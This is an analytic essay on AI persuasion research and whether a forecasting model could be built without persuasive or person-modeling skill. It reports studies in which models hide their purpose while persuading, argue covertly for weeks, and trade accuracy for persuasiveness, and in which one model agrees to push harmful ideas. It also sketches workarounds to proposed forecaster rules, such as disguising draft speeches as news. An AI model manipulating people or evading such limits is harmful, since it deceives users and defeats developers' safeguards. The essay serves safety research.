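Using a reward model to choose among 12 replies raised the average effect of open models from 7.3 points to 9.6. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Frontier models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a frontier model's 12 replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from. That would mean a smaller s in the earlier formula. All 12 replies followed the same persuasive strategy, so the gain might have been larger if the reward model had also chosen between strategies.

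The reward model chooses among another model's replies without changing that model, so the researchers could use it with commercial models whose weights they did not have. Someone could add a reward model to a forecaster in the same way, even if the developer had weakened the forecaster's persuasive writing. But that person would need data on how messages change people's minds, which a forecaster trained on tariffs and elections would not provide.

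### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models eight different instructions about how to persuade. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than this basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. Listeners may doubt that a machine's empathy is real, so these methods may still work well when people use them.

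The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

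However, the number of facts seems to explain little of the reward model's success. On open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3-point rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to individual replies, but the reward model probably also learned something about which facts to use or how to present them.

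Speed also helps AI persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. After practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said, the experts could match it, but only when it was limited to human speed and length. AI also raised nearly three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. A forecaster that can quickly gather and summarize evidence would have much of the same advantage.

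More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81 percent of the 466,769 claims checked were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people an estimated 15.9 points, and 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

Making false claims did not itself seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts. If so, a well-informed forecaster might be able to persuade people for longer without inventing anything.

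### Comparing frontier models

A later study casts some doubt on the importance of facts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The same instruction to provide facts made no difference on average. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so, reducing its effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

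They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, was associated with much larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. But a model may be more likely to urge action when the person already seems to agree, so this does not show that calls to action work. Lin and colleagues had earlier tested facts more directly by forbidding a model to use them, which made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make the model worse in general. Together, these results may mean that a persuader needs some facts, but that current models use plenty without being told to.

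All seven models were persuasive. In the August 2025 experiment, a campaign video raised support for in-state tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the four models tested raised it by an average of 20.3. The November experiment used newer models from three of the four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points on average, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

This ranking does not closely follow general capability. Grok 4 came last, although Chen and colleagues cite a Humanity's Last Exam score for it that was about twice that of OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 was a large advance in general capability but finished in the middle. Persuasiveness did seem to improve from one generation to the next. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so the other companies' older and newer models can each be compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points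 to 6.0 with the newer model, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 points behind to 3.8 ahead. The tuition results show the same pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the margins of error are wide and the models argued both sides only in the second experiment.

Grok 4 would be worth testing as a forecaster because it was very capable but less persuasive than its rivals. It was still more persuasive than the campaign video, though, so a developer could hardly call it unpersuasive.

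### What a developer could leave out

A forecaster needs facts, and withholding them would not help much because users can supply their own. In the 2026 US midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns gave speeches, press releases and other material to AI agents that texted voters, and one vendor's agents discussed only that material.

Removing theory of mind might also reduce a model's persuasiveness less than expected. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring the conversation to the person added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect, which fits Moore and colleagues' finding that models can persuade without theory of mind.

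Dedicated persuasion training is easier to leave out, because a forecaster doesn't need thousands of conversations labeled with changes of opinion. For the open models, leaving out the reward model would cut the persuasive effect by about a quarter, from 9.6 points to 7.3. For frontier models, it would cut the effect by only about 6 percent.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a developer might reduce a forecaster's persuasiveness more by leaving out other training. Companies train their chatbots extensively to be pleasant and helpful in conversation, and a forecaster that only returns probabilities does not need all of that training. Nobody seems to have measured how persuasive a model with less of it would be. The developer would also have to test how persuasive the forecaster is, because fine-tuning a model for a purpose other than persuasion can still make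 it more persuasive.

### Manipulation and longer relationships

Most of these experiments measure the effect of a single political conversation in which the model openly argues for its side. They provide much less evidence about deception, or about the effect of a chatbot that someone talks to every day.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The result is good evidence that hidden political persuasion is harder than the one-off experiments suggest. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone relies on for friendship or medical advice, because the subject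 would come up constantly and the person might trust the chatbot more.

Outside experiments, people may not want the conversation at all. CBS News describes a firm that sent over 3 million campaign texts and got about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 85 texts. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion has the same effect in real politics as in studies.

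*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes models that concealed their purpose while persuading people to sign real UK petitions. This would count as manipulation under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because participants did not fully understand what the model was doing. In the Google DeepMind manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to commit money after the conversation. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, but the results varied by topic (politics, finance and health) and by country (the UK, the US and India). A forecaster that failed to persuade British people about politics might therefore still persuade people in India about health.

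Akbulut and colleagues' main measure counts fair and unfair influence together, which is a problem for anyone who wants a forecaster that informs people without manipulating them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests distinguishing the two by comparing a model's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in groups, question experts and then give their opinions again. If talking with a model moves opinions in the same direction as these polls do, its influence is probably more like informing people than manipulating them.

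They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models that had no instructions to persuade. About 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views, and the average shifts tended to match those in the polls. But the conversations did not bring participants' opinions closer together, as the polls had. A forecaster that discussed its reasoning would probably also change people's minds, even without aiming to. A test that treated every change of opinion as dangerous would penalize the forecaster for explaining things well.

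### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

AI companies have not settled how to treat this risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its main safety framework because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, lists harmful manipulation among four major risks. It sets capability tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, and calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

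Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold, though it calls this exploratory too. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that would plausibly cause severe harm. Google recommends protecting the weights of such a model from insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google would also add safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users before release.

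Refusal training can work, at least against direct requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful ideas, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. But a model trained to refuse can still be skilled at persuasion, and both companies' frameworks focus on controlling how people use a persuasive model. That leaves open whether anyone could build a capable model without that skill.

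## Predicting populations and predicting individuals

One way to build a forecaster that is bad at persuasion might be to let it model populations but not individuals. It could predict turnout, inflation or the spread of a disease, but would not learn to work out what a particular person believes or wants. Statisticians can do good work without this skill, which con artists need to manipulate their victims.

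### Base rates and single minds

Suppose a forecaster must estimate the chance that turnout in a voting district will exceed 62 percent. Turnout in comparable past elections averaged 60 percent. The share of voters over 65 has since grown by 5 percentage points, and they vote at a rate about 20 points higher than everyone else, which adds 1 point. Heavy rain is forecast, which lowered turnout by about 1 point in past elections. The estimate is therefore still 60 percent. If the errors of such estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of turnout above 62 percent is about 25 percent. This method, called base-rate forecasting, starts from what happened in similar cases and adjusts for known differences, without representing what any voter thinks.

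Now suppose the forecaster has to predict whether the district's election chief will keep the polls open late because of the rain. Her decision may depend on whether she believes the weather report, how much she fears a lawsuit and what she thinks the governor wants. The forecaster could still use a base rate, for instance that she extended voting in two of the last eight storms. It would probably have to infer her beliefs to do much better.

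Populations are also easier to predict because, mathematically, individual quirks cancel out in the total. If each of 10,000 residents independently has a 60 percent chance of voting, turnout will land within 1 point of 60 percent about 96 percent of the time. But a forecaster that answers 60 percent for every resident has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. Real voters are not fully independent, since the same rain keeps many of them at home, but a forecaster can still predict a population well while predicting its members badly.

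### Digital twins

Researchers have tested individual prediction with "digital twins", language models that are given one person's survey answers or interview and then predict how that person would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares several twins. Researchers often normalize a twin's accuracy by dividing it by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again later. A score of 1 means the twin predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

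On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, while twins built only from demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. The interviews therefore closed only about a third of the gap between the demographic twins' score and a score of 1, which would match the person's own consistency. Adding survey answers to the interview raised the score to 0.86. On economic games, the score was only 0.66.

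The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Digital twins built from this data matched the real respondents' answers to further questions 72 percent of the time, or 88 percent after normalization. Many survey questions have a popular answer that a model can guess without knowing anything about the respondent, so these figures can overstate how well the twins predict individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested the same people and their twins in a large set of new studies, with the analysis planned in advance, and concluded that the twins largely failed to mimic the people they were modeled on.

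*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Most models predicted scores close to the population average for everyone. Their average error was low because most people are near the average, so the low error is weak evidence of insight into individuals. GPT-4 did somewhat better on certain traits.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. When the choice was between "like" and "dislike", GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right about 67 percent of the time, while always answering "like" would have been right almost 70 percent of the time. The models still showed some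 skill, because they identified some of the dislikes. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on likes and on dislikes, was about 65.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a constant answer. Giving them more detailed profiles barely helped.

All these systems used a questionnaire, an interview or some writing from each person. A system given years of someone's private messages, or a politician's whole public record, might predict that person much more accurately.

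### Predicting a population's answers

Language models can be much better at predicting averages than individuals. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the average answers to personality questions before 600 people answered them. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for questions based on an astrology textbook.

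Language models do worse on current events. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 survey questions as simulated Americans, and its results differed from real surveys by an average of 12 percentage points. It put approval of President Trump at 46 percent, when the real figure was 34 percent. It estimated that 3 percent of Americans had heard a lot about data centers, when 25 percent had. A forecaster that read recent polls would avoid the first mistake, but perhaps not the second, because pollsters rarely ask about new subjects.

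Persuasion, however, depends less on what people currently think than on how a message would change it.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) is the main test of whether a model can predict such changes. It collects 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a simple experiment of this kind, some participants read a message, others do not, and everyone answers the same question.

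For each experiment, GPT-4 received the material, the question and a profile of a fictional participant that gave traits such as age, education and political party. It then estimated how that person would respond. Averaging these estimates over many profiles gave a predicted result for each group, and the difference between the two groups' results was the predicted effect.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version with slightly different data, reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering the results. But GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Human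 forecasters made the same mistake, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

A correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how useful GPT-4 would be to the campaign with 100 drafts, because it covers many experiments on different subjects. Some opinions are easier to shift than others, so suppose 72 percent of the variation in effects came from differences between experiments. A model that perfectly predicted the average effect in each experiment, but predicted the same effect for every message within it, would reach a correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85, and be useless for choosing among drafts about a single bill.

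The paper's second archive is closer to the campaign's problem. It contains 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in all, or about 40 per study compared with about 7 in the main archive. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A campaign could therefore get forecasts roughly as good as an expert panel's for the price of running a language model.

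Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a harmful use, whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection. He suggests that safeguards may need to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing. Ashokkumar and colleagues list misuse and bias among the risks, but recommend the method for uses such as pilot testing.

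Other evidence suggests that models predict average effects better than they predict who will respond. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. A main effect is the average effect of one factor, such as a message, and an interaction occurs when that effect depends on another factor, such as the reader's age. Matching messages to people requires predicting interactions, so on this evidence GPT-4 would be more useful for choosing one advertisement for all voters than a different one for each.

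Models can predict some actions as well as survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. The model performed worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

### Realistic answers and correct effects

Predicting individuals and predicting the effects of messages are different skills, so a developer can't test for both by checking how well a model imitates people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows this using an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of changing people's beliefs and behavior on climate change. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received the participants' profiles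 and predicted their responses.

On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on average, close to the roughly 23 points for simple statistical regressions on real data. But their predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

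Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the smallest errors in individual answers, but it increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Instructing the models to reason through a psychological theory of how values and beliefs lead to action reduced the error in estimated effects in eight of nine, although it did not consistently make individual answers more realistic.

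A model can predict levels of support accurately but miss a message's effect, or the reverse. Suppose a message raises support for a bill from 40 to 43 percent. A model that predicts 52 percent without the message and 58 percent with it is off by 12 and 15 points and doubles the effect, but it correctly predicts that the message raises support. A model that predicts 41 percent for both groups is off by at most 2 points, but it predicts that the message has no effect.

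Li and Ji's results are therefore compatible with those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, who mainly measured whether predicted and real effects were correlated. A model can misjudge the sizes of effects and still rank messages well. So if a forecaster imitates individuals poorly in a test, that isn't evidence that it can't choose effective propaganda.

The models in Li and Ji's study had a weakness that would matter to a propagandist. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on beliefs generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on actions followed no consistent pattern. The model also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 in its simulated data compared with 0.11 in the human data. Larger models may not share this weakness.

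### Choosing a message and writing one

*Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuasionBench, a set of tests that separates predicting which message will do better from writing a good one. In one prediction task, a model sees two similar social media posts from the same account and picks the one that drew more likes, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

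In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 scored about 50 percent when it had a few examples to learn from, GPT-4 about 56 percent and GPT-4o between 60 and 62 percent. Singh and colleagues describe the models' predictions as barely better than random. Yet GPT-4o wrote persuasive text well, losing only 36 percent of its matches against the best human persuader. Like the models that persuade without theory of mind, it did not need much skill at explicit prediction to write persuasively.

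A score near chance is not harmless when there are many drafts to choose from. If predictions and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, a predictor with correlation r puts a random pair in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

An accuracy of 56 percent corresponds to an r of about 0.19, and 62 percent to about 0.37. In the earlier example, where the drafts' effects had a spread of 2 points, choosing the best of 100 drafts would then gain the campaign about 0.9 or 1.8 points of support. (The conversion is rough, because the benchmark's pairs are not random and likes are a poor measure of changed minds.)

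Singh and colleagues also trained a much smaller model (13 billion parameters) on data on how people responded to messages. It scored between 76 and 79 percent, which corresponds to an r of about 0.75 and a gain of about 3.8 points. So this skill depends heavily on specific training data, and even a fairly small model can learn it.

There appear to be no published PersuasionBench results for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap between writing and predicting persists. It has probably narrowed, given the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The nearest recent evidence is the Serbian study, where GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy of about 65.5 percent suggests that predicting reactions to posts is still hard. But the models in that study had to predict how a particular person would react, and they had no second post for comparison.

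The task may also explain part of the gap. GPT-4 was close to chance on PersuasionBench but predicted survey experiments well. Two similar posts from one brand may differ in likes because of timing or luck. The experiments, in contrast, compared material that researchers had designed to have an effect, and averaging over thousands of participants reduced the noise. A developer who tested a forecaster only on PersuasionBench could easily underestimate how well it predicts persuasion.

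### What the boundary protects against

The twin studies and the *Nature* study together show that population prediction can be strong while individual prediction is weak. That supports separability, but individual prediction matters less for mass persuasion. A campaign that sends a message to a million voters and wins over 2 percent of them gains 20,000 supporters without needing to know which ones. Tailoring the message to each person would add little, since personalization had only a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

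Deceiving a chosen person depends more on knowledge of the individual than propaganda does. Someone who wants to trick a company's finance director into approving a false invoice benefits from knowing whom the director trusts, which payments she expects and what would make her suspicious. A forecaster that could predict only how finance directors behave on average would help less. Limiting a forecaster to populations therefore protects better against targeted deception than against propaganda. The protection is still incomplete, because a chatbot can learn about its target during the conversation.

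A developer would also have to decide how large a population must be for the forecaster to answer questions about it. Asking how many members of a nine-person committee will vote yes is formally an aggregate question. However, a user could ask it again leaving out the chair, then subtract the second expected total from the first to get the forecast for the chair. Requiring groups of at least a few thousand people would mostly prevent this, but it would also exclude most questions about parliaments, courts and cabinets.

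A system may still use social modeling to answer an aggregate question. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments by simulating participants one at a time. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) provides a clearer case. It starts from a game in which two players each request a sum from 11 to 20, and a player earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. Someone who expects the opponent to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

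Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths in this way and found the mixture that best matched earlier human players. They then used it to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theory prediction. Although these forecasts were about a population, they relied on modeling what players think about one another.

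### A rule about messages

A narrower rule would forbid forecasts of how people will respond to a message the user has chosen. The forecaster could still estimate the chance that a bill passes or that the United States suspends a tariff. It would not estimate support for the bill after voters see a particular advertisement, or the chance of a suspension if India's government sends a particular letter. Propagandists need a way to compare drafts, and this rule would deny them one. The forecaster could still answer nearly all ordinary forecasting questions, including those about named leaders, and its forecasts of mass opinion would lose almost no accuracy.

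The rule would have some awkward cases. A central bank's announcement that it will keep interest rates low for two years is both a policy and a message, and investors need forecasts of its effects. Health departments would also lose a cheap way to test vaccination leaflets. A developer could make exceptions for approved organizations if it can check who they are.

Users could also disguise a message as news. If the scaffold accepts background documents, a campaign could submit a draft speech as one the president gave yesterday, then ask an ordinary question about next month's polls. By repeating this with 100 drafts, the campaign could rank them by predicted poll results. The developer could prevent this by letting the forecaster read only sources it retrieves itself, but that would make it less useful to companies and governments with relevant information of their own.

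The narrower rule, which forbids message comparisons, protects against propaganda better than the boundary between populations and individuals does. It is worse against targeted deception, because a question about what the finance director believes involves no message. A sensible combination would forbid both message comparisons and inferences about private individuals, while allowing forecasts of officials' public decisions. This would preserve most of what people want from a forecaster, but the forecaster would still know a good deal about powerful people.

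Both rules are easier to apply to a system's answers than to what it learns. Leaving questions about messages out of a forecaster's training would not remove the ability GPT-4 showed on survey experiments, but it could prevent the kind of improvement Singh and colleagues got by training a small model on people's responses.

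## Forecasting what governments, companies and other strategic actors will do

Even a forecaster limited to officials' public decisions needs to know a lot about officials. A more cautious developer might try to build one with no social modeling at all, but would then have to work out which questions it could no longer answer well. AI safety is a useful test case because people who work on it want forecasts about technology and about a few companies and governments whose actions depend on one another's.

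### Ten questions about AI safety

The table lists ten questions that someone planning AI safety work might ask in December 2026. It sorts them by whether the answer depends most on a technical trend, the combined choices of many people, or the decision of a named strategic actor, meaning an organization or person who is also anticipating what others will do.

| Question | Main type | Where a few people's decisions enter |
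|---|---|---|
| How long a software task will the best public model complete by the end of 2027? | Technical trend | Companies' spending on training |
| Will AI solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by then? | Technical trend | Whether a company devotes enough computing power to one |
| How much cheaper will it be to run a model as good as today's best? | Technical trend | Companies' pricing |
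| What share of US businesses will use AI at the end of 2027? | Aggregate | Hardly at all |
| How many software vulnerabilities will people report in 2027? | Aggregate | Companies' rules for disclosing flaws that AI finds |
| What share of Americans will favor a pause in AI development? | Aggregate | A few prominent campaigners and politicians |
| Will all six companies that promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31 do so? | Named actor | Six companies and the White House |
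| Will China finalize its proposed export controls on AI technology by mid-2027? | Named actor | The Chinese leadership |
| Will OpenAI pause any frontier training before July 2027? | Named actor | A few executives |
| Will the US Congress let the government block dangerous models by the end of 2027? | Named actor | Party leaders, a few swing votes and the president |

Four of the ten questions are about named actors, though that proportion means little because the questions are hand-picked. Answers to those four would probably change a safety organization's plans soonest, and a few people's decisions also affect the outcomes of most of the other six.

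Answering the software question takes the least knowledge of people. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of task these models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, task length will grow tenfold in a year, but if the doubling time lengthens to six months, it will grow fourfold. A forecaster could choose between these figures using data on computing power and past results, without considering what anybody believes.

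The auditor question is harder. Suppose each company has a 95 percent chance of meeting the deadline. If they decide independently, the chance that all six meet it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. But the companies watch one another, and if each will comply as long as the others do, the chance could be close to 95 percent. To choose between these estimates, a forecaster has to judge how much each company's decision depends on what it expects its rivals to do, which is opponent modeling.

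For the question about pauses, a forecaster could start by counting past ones. OpenAI announced two pauses in 2026, in August and September. If pauses happen at random at an average rate of two a year, the chance of at least one in the next six months is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. If the forecaster looked back three years and found only those two, the same method would give 28 percent. Which period is the better guide depends partly on the technical question of whether OpenAI's new safeguards make pauses less necessary, and partly on how its executives now feel about pausing.

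China's export controls also have precedents, so a forecaster could look up how long earlier drafts took to become final. It would have more trouble judging whether Beijing might hold the list back to bargain with Washington.

### Predicting decisions in conflicts

If social modeling helps with such questions, people should predict a conflict better when they consider it from the participants' point of view. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this on real disputes.

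*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with a story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company facing a new wholesale market. Its executives played the managers of rival generators in a series of trading simulations. The results differed so much from their expectations that the executives ignored them. A Contact manager later said that the role-playing had predicted the market correctly and that ignoring it had hurt the company. Game theory, which calculates what rational players would do, had not helped.

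Green gave participants short, disguised descriptions of real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. One was a dispute between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria had started to fill a reservoir on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries had moved troops to the border. The possible outcomes were that Syria would release more water, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Iraq would declare war. Some students chose the outcome they thought most likely. Game theorists used whatever methods they liked. Other students played the roles of the people involved and negotiated with each other, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

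In the first experiment, role-players were right 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent and students using unaided judgment 28 percent. The game theorists' advantage over the students came almost entirely from one of the six cases, in which the parties did not interact. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped that case and added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists consider suitable for their methods.

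Two further studies help explain the results. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), specialists in subjects such as industrial relations judged the same eight conflicts. *Role Thinking* tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes by having participants think about how each party would see the situation, without acting anything out.

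| Method | Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | Students | 31% |
| Unaided judgment | Specialists | 32% |
| Game theory | Game theorists | 31% |
| Thinking oneself into the roles | Students | 33% |
| Thinking oneself into the roles | Naval postgraduate students | 31% |
| Acting out the roles | Students | 62% |

(*Role Thinking* used nine conflicts, on which acting out the roles was right 60 percent of the time.)

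Acting out the conflict doubled accuracy compared with unaided judgment, while deliberately imagining other people's views barely helped. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are too complicated to think through because the parties react to each other many times and change as they do so. Role-players only have to respond to one offer at a time, and the outcome emerges from their negotiation without anyone having to predict it.

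A language model can play every role in a dispute and repeat the negotiation hundreds of times, which would have taken Green hundreds of students. A model that can realistically play a trade minister is useful for forecasting tariffs, but also for rehearsing ways to mislead the minister. Making the model worse at answering questions about people's beliefs might not make it much worse at role-playing, so a developer who wants to withhold social modeling from a forecaster would also have to test how realistically it plays a role.

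The evidence has limits. Acting out the roles beat game theory in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the methods were equally good, but eight is a small sample and largely the same researchers ran all these studies. The disguises also kept participants from looking up the history of the dispute, as a modern forecasting system would. The studies counted correct choices and did not measure the accuracy of probabilities. Human experts would probably have done badly on that measure too. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 percent.

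### Reading minds in a market

A market price is an aggregate, but it can reveal what particular traders know. *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010) tested whether theory of mind helps people predict prices, using recordings of a small experimental market. Twenty students had traded a stock that would pay between 0 and 50 cents. Some were insiders who had received an estimate within 10 cents of the true payment. An insider with an estimate of 40 cents would buy at 25 cents, and such purchases tended to push up the price.

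Other participants then watched the recordings, in which buy and sell orders appeared as moving circles. The *Internet Appendix for ‘Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”’* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010) describes how the recording stopped at intervals and participants predicted whether the price would be higher, lower or the same ten seconds later, earning a dollar for each correct answer. They also took two tests of theory of mind. In one, they predicted the movements of geometric shapes that seem to act like people, such as a large triangle bullying a small one. In the other, they judged what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the person's eyes.

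In *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks* (Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty, 2018), skill at predicting prices correlated with scores on the shapes test (0.35) and the eyes test (0.30), but not with scores on a test of mathematics and logic. Each of the first two tests accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in forecasting skill. With 43 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.59 for the shapes test and reaches zero for the eyes test. The market display also consisted of moving shapes, so part of the correlation with the shapes test may reflect skill at following shapes.

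Theory of mind can also mislead. Bossaerts and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which nobody had inside information, yet prices sometimes rose far above the stock's value. Theory of mind was associated with staying invested in these bubbles. People who are good at detecting intentions may see intentions in random trading.

In a larger study, *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets* (2021), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues had people work out a stock's true value from the trading, rather than predict its next price. Intelligence helped when prices were close to the true value. The effect of theory of mind depended on how wrong the prices were and how the screen displayed them. When prices were far from the true value, people with manipulative personalities made better forecasts. Corgnet and colleagues had expected this because manipulative people tend to suspect others of manipulation,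 and so are less likely to take a price at face value.

The personality test measures willingness to manipulate, such as being prepared to fake friendship for favors, and not skill at it. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that forecasting and manipulation are hard to separate. A developer could perhaps teach a forecaster to distrust suspicious prices without teaching it to deceive anyone. Together, the trader studies suggest that a forecaster without theory of mind would lose some accuracy on prices that reflect secret knowledge, and might avoid a few mistakes in bubbles.

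### Calculating a decision from what each actor wants

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades forecasting political decisions with computer models based on game theory. In the basic approach, experts on a dispute list everyone who can influence the decision and estimate what each one wants, how much influence they have and how much they care about the issue. The model then uses these estimates to predict the outcome of the bargaining.

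A much simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the White House and six companies disagree about whether to delay the deadline for auditors by 60 days. Each side's weight is its influence multiplied by its interest, and the heavier side wins. The companies have an influence of 40 and an interest of 0.9, for a weight of 36. Safety groups, which oppose the delay, have a weight of 10. The White House also opposes it and has an influence of 100. If its interest is 0.3, the opponents' total weight is 40, and the deadline stands. If its interest is 0.2, the total is 30, and the companies get their delay. (These numbers are invented, and the real models also let actors make offers and change position.)

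The calculation requires no understanding of people, but its result depends on a judgment about how much the White House cares. In the usual method, human experts supply that judgment. They could also supply it to a forecaster without social modeling, but the forecaster would then need a panel of experts for every dispute.

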